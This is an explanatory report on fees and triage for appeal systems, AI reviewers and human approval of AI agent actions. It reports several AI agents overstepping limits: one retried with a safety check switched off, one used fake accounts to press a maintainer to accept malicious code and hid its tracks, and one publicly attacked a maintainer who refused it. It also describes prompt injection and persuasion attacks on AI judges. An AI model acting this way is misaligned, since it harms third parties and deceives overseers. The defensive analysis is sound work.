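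The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) reports that the number of claims fell by 66–70% and stayed low after employment tribunals began charging fees. A government review attributed only about 8% to the improving economy. Before the fees began, officials had modelled a drop of 1–5% for every £100 of fee.

A consistently smaller share of claims succeeded after the fees came in, and the government accepted that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead. Claims clearly became larger, though. Awards below £3,000 fell from 34% to 8% of successful race discrimination claims, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

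The model predicts this for a flat fee when stakes vary. For example, a worker might have a £500 claim for unpaid wages, a 70% chance of winning and a £390 fee that the employer must refund if she wins. If payment were certain, she would gain £233 on average. But only about half of successful claimants received their money in full. If her employer has a 50% chance of paying everything and otherwise pays nothing, she loses about £78 on average. The court observed that no sensible person would pursue such a claim unless virtually certain of winning and being paid.

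Waivers didn't solve the problem. The government had expected about 77% of claimants to qualify for a full or partial waiver, but only about 29% received one by 2016. A couple with £3,000 in savings got no help with a £390 fee, however low their income. Officials could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

The fees also missed their other goals. After waivers, they covered 13% of the tribunals' costs, compared with the third the government had forecast. Settlements through the conciliation service didn't increase, and some commentators thought employers were waiting to see whether the worker would pay. In July 2017 the court ruled the fees unlawful because they effectively prevented access to justice for people who couldn't reasonably afford them and for those whose claims were too small to be worth the fee.

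The judges contrasted this with the County Court, where online fees started at £50 for claims of up to £300 and rose with the amount claimed. An operator that charges a fee should scale it in a similar way.

### Charging claims firms at the Financial Ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service remains free for consumers who complain themselves, but since April 2025 it has charged law firms and claims management companies that complain on their behalf. In the first year, each firm got ten free cases and then paid £250 per case, with £175 refunded if the ombudsman upheld the complaint. The main figures in *Charging professional representatives*, the service's review of that year, leave out complaints about motor finance commission, which other events had disrupted.

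| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share upheld | 25% | 37% |
| Share abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Cases directly from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share upheld | 35% | 30% |

The shares of cases upheld in 2025/26 cover only the first nine months, and many cases were still open. The open cases may also make the share abandoned look too low, but it was still 1% when the ombudsman counted only closed cases.

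Representatives brought 92% fewer cases, and the cases they brought were better. This result is more encouraging than the tribunals', and Shavell's assumptions help explain why. A firm that has handled thousands of complaints knows its chances far better than a worker who has just lost her job, and it can spread the risk over many cases.

But the ombudsman's conclusion that access has been maintained is doubtful. If the shares upheld applied to every case referred, successful cases from representatives fell from about 21,300 to 2,600. If the ombudsman calculates those shares without abandoned and withdrawn cases, both numbers are lower, but the fall is still more than 80%. Direct cases rose by about 21,700 while represented cases fell by 78,100, so at most 28% of the missing cases were brought directly, for free, instead.

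Across both routes, cases fell by 23% and successful cases by about 26%, so the share upheld hardly changed, from 31% to 30%. These rough figures suggest that the charge reduced the workload without improving the mix of cases. The result would be better than they suggest if some consumers settled with their bank before reaching the ombudsman, as may have happened. The representatives the ombudsman surveyed disagreed about whether such settlements had become more common.

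Representatives told the ombudsman that they had become more risk-averse and were often dropping low-value cases, as the model predicts. They also said paying in advance and waiting for the refund strained their cash flow. Since April 2026, most have paid only when a case closes, and a £2,000 annual allowance has replaced the ten free cases.

### Making the operator pay

An operator that has to pay whenever someone contests its decision has a reason to decide more carefully. Banks and other financial firms, for example, pay the ombudsman a fee for each case. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2025), the fee was £650, or £475 when a paying representative lost or withdrew the case.

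Appellants can also use such fees as a threat. Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman* quotes a Treasury consultation that reported concerns about claims firms "weaponising" case fees to make financial firms settle. Even after the reform, paying a baseless claim can be cheaper than contesting it. If a customer makes a baseless claim for £300 and the bank is certain to win, but winning would cost it £475, the bank saves £175 by paying the claim.

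Europe's outside dispute bodies have a similar arrangement for online platforms. To prevent abuse, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles social media disputes, announced the same deposit as in the example above, €5 refunded to users who won. But heise online later reported that the centre had not yet asked users to pay and was funded mainly by the €95 it charged platforms per case. Another body charges users nothing, according to ADR Center's *Service Fees*.

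Demand for Appeals Centre Europe has grown quickly. It received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope, and over 24,000 in the year to March 2026, more than half of them eligible. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Many of the users therefore had good cases. These figures can't show the effect of a €5 deposit, because they include no comparison with a period when users paid.

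A refundable deposit can separate good appeals from bad ones only if the decisions do, so it would also do little when users win by default. Appeals Centre Europe decides for the user when a platform doesn't supply the content in an eligible dispute, which happens often with suspended accounts. If a platform sent nothing in 80% of eligible disputes over suspended accounts, a user who had broken the rules would get the deposit back at least 80% of the time.

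Some operators of email blocklists, which mail providers use to reject messages from suspected spammers, have charged for faster removal. This creates a bad incentive. If an operator keeps €50 from each wrongly listed business that pays, it earns money from its own mistakes. A spammer whose mail is profitable can also pay, and then start again. There don't seem to be reliable public figures on how these fees affect the number of removal requests or the share that are justified.

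| Who pays | Whom it makes more careful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Appellant | People with a poor chance or little at stake | Good appeals over small amounts disappear |
| Representative | Firms that file in bulk | People who need help don't get it |
| Operator | The operator, before it makes or defends a doubtful decision | Appellants use the fee to force a settlement |

### A deposit that most losers get back

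An operator can spare honest people most of the cost of a deposit by keeping it only when reviewers mark an appeal as baseless. In the earlier example, reviewers refused 20% of good appeals but marked only 2% as baseless, compared with 60% of bad ones. If every refused appeal forfeits a €5 deposit, appealing is worthwhile for an honest user with an 80% chance of winning when more than €1.25 is at stake, and for a guilty user with a 5% chance when more than €95 is at stake. With an €8 deposit that only baseless appeals forfeit, the guilty user's threshold stays about the same, at €96, but the honest user's falls to 20 cents.

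The rule also helps people who lose their appeals because the rulebook is bad. If reviewers marked 10% of the good appeals about medical photographs as baseless, those users would need €10 at stake instead of more than €57. An appeal should count as baseless if the operator discovers that its documents are forged. The deposit won't stop a forger with thousands of euros to gain, though, so someone still has to phone the supplier to check the documents.

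A free allowance can protect people who can't afford a fee or deposit. The ombudsman gave each representative ten free cases, so 443 of the 486 that filed in the first year paid nothing. Most private users rarely appeal, so two or three free appeals a year would exempt nearly all of them. The operator should give the allowance only to accounts that existed well before the disputed decision, so that people can't get more free appeals by opening new accounts.

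## Sorting appeals and using AI to review them

A deposit reduces the number of appeals, but staff may still be unable to read them all. The operator then needs to triage them, which means deciding which to read first, who reads them, and which, if any, to leave unread.

### Five ways to order the queue

| Order | Main advantage | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Nobody has to judge appeals in advance | Filing thousands within minutes |
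| Harm if the decision is wrong | Reaches people who can't wait | False claims of urgency |
| Likely success | Corrects the most mistakes per review | Copying appeals that succeeded |
| Public benefit | One answer can help many people | Presenting a private dispute as a public issue |
| Lottery | Speed and polish don't help | Entering through linked accounts |

Reviewing appeals in the order they arrive works badly when a flood of them comes in. If the spam ring files its 50,000 appeals on Saturday morning and the team decides 1,000 a day, an honest user who files that afternoon will wait 50 days.

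Putting urgent cases first helps only if the operator can tell which ones are urgent. Suppose staff can read 2,000 of 10,000 appeals, 500 are truly urgent, and the form has a box for urgent cases. If a fifth of the other appellants tick it too, 2,400 appeals claim priority, and staff miss about 80 of the urgent ones. If everyone ticks it, staff reach only about 100 of the 500. The operator's own records, such as how much money it has frozen or whether an account earns income, are harder to fake. Where no record can help, as with a threat of violence, the operator should accept the claim until someone can review it.

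The ICO, the UK's information regulator, considers both harm and public benefit when sorting complaints about personal data. Its *Data protection framework* lists the criteria, including how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they include children, and whether the regulator already knows about the issue. Staff log some complaints without investigating them further, but the complainant can ask for a review and add details about the harm. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that case officers now have more discretion to archive lower-risk cases. The regulator told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high. Some respondents to the ICO's consultation feared that it would no longer investigate complaints adequately.

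The regulator also plans to count complaints about each organisation and take a closer look when the number passes a threshold. A competitor could file false complaints to trigger that closer look, but would gain little because passing the threshold doesn't lead to automatic action.

When the ICO (2023) began giving priority to freedom of information complaints with significant public interest, the Commissioner wrote in its *Prioritisation framework for handling FOI/EIR complaints* that priority would not affect the outcome, which would depend on the evidence. Someone who exaggerates the public interest can therefore get an earlier decision, but this doesn't make the ICO more likely to uphold the complaint.

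Publishing the triage criteria makes them easier to game, but keeping them secret can make people doubt that the outcomes are fair. A practitioner quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* warned that people will undermine even an effective triage process if they don't believe its outcomes are fair.

### Ranking 10,000 appeals by likely success

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 appeals are good. If staff read 2,000 chosen at random, they will find about 200 good ones. Suppose instead that software ranks the appeals by likely success and puts 60% of the good ones in the top fifth. Staff who read that fifth will find 600, three times as many for the same work, but 400 good appeals will remain unread.

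| | Appeals | Good appeals | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth, which staff read | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| The rest | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |

In practice, the operator doesn't know that there are 400, because nobody has read those appeals. If it trains the ranking software only on appeals that staff have read, the software can't learn what it is missing. Similarly, *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that an operator's records can't show how many unappealed removals were wrong, so the operator has to sample them.

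The operator should therefore spend some reviews on randomly chosen low-ranked appeals. Suppose staff read the top 1,800 and a random 200 of the other 8,200. If the good appeals are evenly spread within the top fifth, staff find 540 in the top 1,800 and about 11 in the sample, which is 49 fewer than they would find by reading the top 2,000. The operator can then estimate that about 460 good appeals lie outside the top 1,800, give or take 260. After five such batches, the margin shrinks to about 120.

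The sample can also show why the software misses good appeals. If 300 of those 460 appeals are about medical photographs, about seven of the 11 good ones in the sample will be too, and the operator can see what to fix.

An online platform in the EU has to decide every appeal, so it can't leave 8,000 of them permanently unread. It can use a ranking only to set the order in which it reviews appeals and how much attention each one gets.

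### Drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for a larger role for chance in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should still have some chance of getting it. A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim some chance, with better odds for people whose claims are stronger. Jain and colleagues add that software's estimates of whose claim is stronger are often uncertain, and that when many decision-makers use similar software, the same people can lose every time.

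In the example, appeals in the top fifth are six times as likely to be good as the rest. A lottery weighted to match would give each appeal in the top fifth a 60% chance of a review and each of the others a 10% chance. Staff would find 360 + 40 = 400 good appeals. Someone whose good appeals always rank low would get a review one time in ten instead of never, but 200 fewer wronged people in each batch would get a review.

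That seems to give up too much when the ranking is this informative. A lottery makes more sense among appeals with nearly equal scores, where the ranking is a poor guide to which are good. According to mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, the British Academy, a research funder, similarly draws lots among applications above a cutoff score, saving both sides the work of further comparisons. A lottery for appeals should give each group of linked accounts one entry per case, or a ring will file more appeals to get more entries.

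### Forms, duplicates and specialist queues

*Mapping Community Appeals Systems* (Lee, Doan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 volunteer moderators of communities on the chat platform Discord. Nearly all asked users why they had been penalized and why their appeal should be accepted. Many also asked what the person would do differently. Larger communities often set up a separate Discord server for appeals, where moderators could see every case, ask follow-up questions and hide their names from abusive users. Some communities excluded the moderator who had imposed the penalty from the appeal, and some sent serious cases to senior staff.

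Several communities refused appeals that arrived too soon, for example within two weeks of the offence. This filters out angry replies, but it also makes a wrongly banned user wait. One moderator said his community couldn't strictly enforce a waiting period because staff make mistakes too.

The moderators also treated a long appeal as a sign of effort and remorse, although length is now weak evidence of either. They said they could easily recognise AI-written appeals, but they would have noticed only the careless ones. mySociety, a British civic technology group, instead recommends encouraging clear, accurate and concise submissions. A length limit on each answer does this, provided people with complicated cases can ask for more space.

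Grouping duplicate appeals lets staff check a sample and reverse the remaining decisions in bulk. If 500 of the 10,000 appeals came from one faulty update, reading only 50 of them would free staff to review 450 other appeals. The operator should group appeals by its own records, such as which version of the classifier removed the post. If it groups them by wording, a spammer can copy a sentence from the victims' appeals and get his own removal reversed along with theirs.

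Specialist queues send cases to reviewers who know the language, the medical context or common forgeries. The operator should use its own records to assign each case to a queue, because appellants who can choose a queue will soon learn which reviewers are most lenient. Small queues back up easily, so some staff should be able to work in more than one.

### AI as first reviewer

The best argument for AI review is that software can read every appeal. Suppose an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers in earlier examples, refusing 20% of good appeals and granting 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 appeals, it would recommend granting 1,250, of which 800 are good. If staff checked all 1,250, 800 good appeals would reach a person, compared with 600 from the ranking. Staff would still have 750 reviews left for the refusals.

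Whether AI reviewers are that accurate depends on the case. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) tested one on suspended sellers' appeals that one human reviewer had rejected and a second had re-examined. A language model on its own matched the second reviewer in 70.8% of cases. Its output often described documents as looking authentic although nobody had checked them. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to link each conclusion to a documented check and could request more information instead of guessing. It reached 95.8% when the model could also use structured records of how reviewers had resolved similar cases.

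The test set was small. The three percentages fit 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24, so the last improvement may amount to two cases. The live trial is better evidence. Over four weeks, the system matched the human decision in 132 of 136 appeals (97.1%, though the paper's abstract gives 96.3%). None of its 47 recommended reinstatements was for a seller whom the human reviewer kept suspended, but with so few recommendations, the true rate of wrongful reinstatements could be as high as about 6%. Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to information the system didn't have. Their figures imply that in one mismatch, instead of asking for more information, the system recommended refusing a seller whom the human reinstated.

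An AI reviewer that matches human reviewers can still be wrong, especially where those reviewers lack context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight AI moderation systems and an older tool on slurs that some members of the targeted groups use with pride. None reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models definitions didn't solve the problem. If the first classifier and the AI reviewer share this weakness, the reviewer will uphold the classifier's mistakes on appeal.

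A more modest use is to have AI prepare cases for people to decide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that summarise evidence and draft policy-based justifications to reduce moderators' workload. But if a summary leaves out the sentence in which a user explains a surgical scar, a moderator who reads only the summary will probably refuse the appeal. An operator can test for this by having some staff decide a sample of cases from summaries and others decide the same cases from the full files.

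### How arguments change an AI reviewer's verdict

People write appeals to persuade, and AI reviewers can be swayed too easily. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models on assessing answers with and without an explanation. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often on average. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often.

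These weren't appeals, but if fluent writing had a similar effect in the example above, the AI might recommend granting 17.7% of bad appeals instead of 5%. Staff would then have about 1,590 bad appeals to check along with the 800 good ones, which is more than they could manage.

Persistent objections can also change an AI reviewer's verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts. The most effective scripted objection, on average, was a made-up claim that other reviewers disagreed, which altered 19–71% of verdicts, depending on the task. A second AI that adapted its arguments altered 62–91%. On tasks with a correct answer, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under adaptive pressure moved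 away from it.

The researchers chose borderline cases, which raised the scripted rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, those rates were 5–13 points lower, but the adaptive AI succeeded about as often as before. They didn't test human reviewers in the same way, so people may also give in to persistent appellants. A sizeable minority of the changes were corrections, so a reviewer that never reconsidered would harm some honest users.

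The quality of the argument can matter as much as persistence. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 AI judges on 15 legal cases that had divided real appeal courts. Four models acted as advocates, randomly assigned to the two sides. If the advocate made no difference, each would have won about half the time. Instead, the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge. These cases had no agreed right answer, and a good judge should respond to good arguments, but an appeal channel that worked this way would favour people with better writing software.

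An AI reviewer's confidence is a poor predictor of whether its verdict will survive a challenge. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), AI judges expressed high confidence throughout, but when challenged they reversed 43% of decisions on cases where they had initially agreed with each other and 75% on the cases where they had disagreed, of which there were only 17. *Jagged Judges* also found that disagreement between models was the best simple predictor of an unstable verdict. An operator can therefore run several models and send the cases they disagree on to a person.

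### Instructions hidden in submitted documents

Some adversaries hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a document. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 12 models that reviewed 898 scientific papers. The hidden instruction told the model to write a positive review, and a human reader wouldn't have noticed it. For three of the models, it raised 67–71% of the papers they had originally scored below 8 out of 10 to 8 or higher. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 1.8%.

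The choice of model therefore matters a lot, though the study tested only one way of hiding instructions and no defences. Even if only 1.8% of the spam ring's 50,000 appeals succeeded, it would get back 900 accounts. Human reviewers with a 5% error rate would restore more, 2,500, by mistake. But an attacker who finds an instruction that works can reuse it in every later appeal, while human errors are harder to reproduce.

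### Safeguards for AI review

These studies suggest several precautions:

1. Treat everything an appellant submits as untrusted. The AI reviewer should fill in fixed fields, such as the disputed rule and the evidence for each claim, and have no power to restore accounts or release money.
2. Compare the text that software extracts from a document with what a person would see on the page. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a bad scan, so it should lead to a human check and not a refusal.
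3. Check important claims against records the appellant doesn't control. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this also makes the AI more accurate.
4. Have the AI judge the case once without the appellant's argument and once with it. If the verdict changes because of a fact that someone can check, check it. If only the wording could have changed it, send the case to a person.
5. Don't let appellants debate with the AI. If they have new evidence, start a fresh review that leaves out the earlier exchange.
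6. Have a person decide before refusing an appeal with serious effects, such as one over a frozen bank balance or a seller's livelihood.
7. Plant test cases with known answers among the real ones, including good appeals in clumsy language, bad appeals in fluent prose and documents with hidden instructions. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The fourth precaution roughly doubles the computing cost but adds no delay that an appellant would notice. The sixth costs much more because it uses staff time. It protects people with good appeals only if the staff member actually reviews the case.

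### What EU law requires of the human reviewer

The Digital Services Act's ban on fully automated appeal decisions applies only to online platforms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers banks and credit bureaus. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

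Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily exempt it from the EU rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, the human's involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

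The practical case for having a person examine each appeal is just as strong. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly refuses 200 good appeals. A person who examines each case and catches 80% of the mistakes will correct 160 of them. Someone who reads only the AI's conclusion and overrules it at random 2% of the time will correct about four. The other 196 appellants will be told that a person reviewed their case, which may discourage them from taking it further.

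Even a genuine second review can achieve little. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* cites a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent cases back.

An operator can make human review more independent by having staff record their own decision before they see the AI's. It can also test reviewers by occasionally attaching a wrong recommendation to an invented case. A reviewer who usually catches 80% of these errors would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so someone who misses five in a row probably isn't reading the cases. They may have too many to read, since a reviewer with a target of one appeal a minute has little choice but to agree with the AI.

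## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

A reviewer who agrees with almost everything is also the main weakness of approval requests. An agent that writes code, pays invoices or sends messages usually needs approval for only some of its steps. Its requests join a queue, as appeals do, but it can ask again within seconds of a refusal.

Unlike an appellant, an agent has no right to a hearing, so an operator can set much stricter limits on it than on a person. But those limits still hurt the agent's user, who has to wait while a safe and useful action stays blocked.

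### Volume, outsiders and persistence

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to pay her company's suppliers, and it asks her to approve each payment. If it asks about 60 payments a day and all of them have been fine for a month, she will probably stop comparing account numbers. She would then miss a wrong payment, even though nobody has attacked her.

An outsider can also steer the agent. A fraudster can hide instructions in an invoice, as adversaries do to sway AI reviewers, telling the agent to pay into a different bank account. The agent then asks the bookkeeper to approve what it describes as a routine payment. Fewer requests would give her more time to check each one, but she would still need to see the account number the money would actually go to, because the fraudster has influenced the agent's description.

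Sometimes the agent itself presses for approval. If a reviewer refuses a payment because the order number is missing, the agent may ask again in more urgent terms, or ask her colleague. This can happen without a fraudster's involvement, and without the agent having goals of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "overeager" agents that try to help but go beyond what the user would allow. For example, when a pre-release check failed, one agent tried again with the check switched off.

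OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security nonprofit, includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" in its list of 17 threats. It describes attackers who send reviewers too many requests or invent deadlines so that they approve without looking. It advises operators to put risky requests first, automate low-risk approvals, cap the number of requests, spread the work among reviewers, and flag risky actions that someone first refused and later approved. The advice is sensible, but OWASP doesn't say where to set the caps, and it mainly blames attackers for overload, although reviewing 60 genuine payments a day can cause it too. According to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), a separate OWASP list includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

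### How carefully people review requests

The best data come from coding agents, which ask for approval before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier figure was 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users click without reading. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users don't read the requests, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* drew a similar conclusion from the 93% rate. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but people can reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach.

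In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That drop suggests fatigue or habit, but testers missed most of the commands even early on, so shortening the queue won't by itself make reviewers careful.

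The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer with a live customer database might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which used the study to promote an automated alternative, doesn't report how long people looked at each request, so it's hard to tell whether they misunderstood the command or never read it. A clearer display would help people understand commands, and fewer requests would make them more likely to read each one.

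The alternative, called auto mode, has software review the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding their review would have stopped few others. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the tasks may have differed.

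Many people stop reviewing individual requests. In Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A jc-aiwiki summary of an Anthropic study reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This can work when the agent designs a program badly, but it is too late once a payment has gone out.

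### From 400 requests a day to 40

Suppose a company's agents make 400 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, or two every five days. A tired reviewer who misses half of the harmful requests lets one through every five days. Now suppose software approves the routine requests and leaves her 40 a day, including every harmful one. She can spend three minutes on each instead of 30 seconds and still finish in two hours, down from more than three. If she then misses only a tenth of the harmful requests, one gets through every 25 days.

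This fivefold gain depends on the filter catching every risky action. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 risky actions that its agents had attempted in real sessions, the filter let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests the filter lets through | Share of the rest the reviewer misses | One gets through every |
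|---|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, no filter | Not applicable | 50% | 5 days |
| 40 requests, perfect filter | 0% | 10% | 25 days |
| 40 requests, imperfect filter | 17% | 10% | 10 days |
| 40 requests, perfect filter, reviewer like the fresh testers | 0% | 83% | 3 days |

If the filter lost 44% of the harmful requests, the gain would disappear. The last row is worse than the first because the tired reviewer in this example is far better than the testers were. An operator can test its own reviewers with planted cases, as it would for appeals. If it planted one request a day that looked dangerous but did nothing if approved, then after 60 days it could easily tell a reviewer who misses a tenth of them from one who misses half.

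A more cautious filter misses fewer risky actions but gives the reviewer more to read. Auto mode first runs a quick check, which wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of risky ones. A slower check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the company sent a person everything the quick check flagged, she would have about 34 requests a day to review. At the same 10% reviewer error rate, one harmful action would get through every 16 days.

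Filters also have to withstand attacks from outsiders. Anthropic commissioned a test of whether planted instructions could make coding agents leak data or commit fraud. The attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, though OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

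### Pressure on software maintainers

An operator's approval settings protect its own reviewers, but agents can also pressure strangers. For example, a free software project's maintainer decides which proposed changes to accept, so each proposal is in effect an approval request from someone they may never have met.

People were exploiting overstretched reviewers before AI agents could. XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, had essentially one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022, posters using other little-known names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help run it. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was a hobby. He gradually gave Tan the right to approve changes and publish releases.

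In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that could have let its creators run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most systems hadn't yet installed the affected releases. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, and the suspicion that the same people ran the complaining accounts remains unproven.

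The complaints pushed Collin to share the job of reviewing changes, rather than to accept one particular change. Tan could then approve the harmful changes alone. An agent could gain similar power by changing its own permissions, which auto mode blocks by default.

In July 2026, an AI agent spent a few days using fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent used its internet access to submit the code to a real project, researched the maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer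 refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs, but the test conditions were too unusual to assume that rate applies to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developer's cybersecurity filters and hadn't told the model to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route.

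In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report a follow-up investigation into why the model behaved this way, which UK AISI summarises in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). They replayed the moment before the agent submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the model then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it went ahead with the attack in every replay they observed with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, placed in a summary of the agent's earlier work, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A direct instruction from the user might have been more effective.

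The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. In one example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though human programmers use such files too. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to an agent's assurance that an action is safe.

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors. Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that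 AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. If the improvement comes mostly from awareness, good test results are weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a refusal in real use.

Agents can also keep applying pressure after a refusal. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. Limiting the number of proposals wouldn't have protected him, because the attack took place outside the review process. Operators can prevent more of this by restricting what an agent can reach. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring of its tests since its own incident.

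### Limits on requests and what they cost

| Design | Most useful against | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for what is hard to undo | Too many routine requests | People who repair mistakes that nobody reviewed |
| A request budget for each agent | One agent taking all the reviewer's time | Users with large but legitimate jobs |
| Refusals that bind later requests | Repeated asking | Users whose safe request a reviewer refused |
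| Evidence the agent didn't write | Misleading descriptions | Reviewers, who have more to read |
| A pause when the queue is full | Hurried approvals | Everyone whose agent is waiting |

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without review, because programmers can restore earlier versions. The automated reviewer checks shell commands and changes outside the project. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work.

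The drawback of this design is that someone has to undo mistakes later. Suppose 360 of the company's 400 daily requests are easy to reverse, and 2% of those are wrong. Undoing about seven mistakes at five minutes each takes about 36 minutes a day, while reading all 360 requests at 30 seconds each takes three hours. The time saved shrinks if people notice a mistake only after other work depends on it. Payments and messages to customers should stay on the approval list, since the company can't reliably take them back.

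A request budget keeps one agent from crowding out the rest. If ten agents share a reviewer who can read 40 requests a day, each could make four. An agent that has used all four by 11 a.m. has to wait until the next day, even if its fifth request is safe and urgent, so the user should be able to move unused requests from one agent to another. Helper agents should share the budget of the agent that started them, just as linked accounts should share an allowance of appeals. A budget also encourages agents to pack several actions into one request, so reviewers need to be able to approve some parts and refuse others.

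As with repeated appeals, reviewer error alone can let a repeated request through. If a reviewer independently misses 10% of harmful requests, an agent that asks five times has a 41% chance of getting approval. Making the first refusal binding keeps the chance at 10%. The refusal has to cover the action and its target, however the agent words the request and whichever colleague it asks. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as the three attacks in AISI's 25 replays show, so separate software should withhold the permission.

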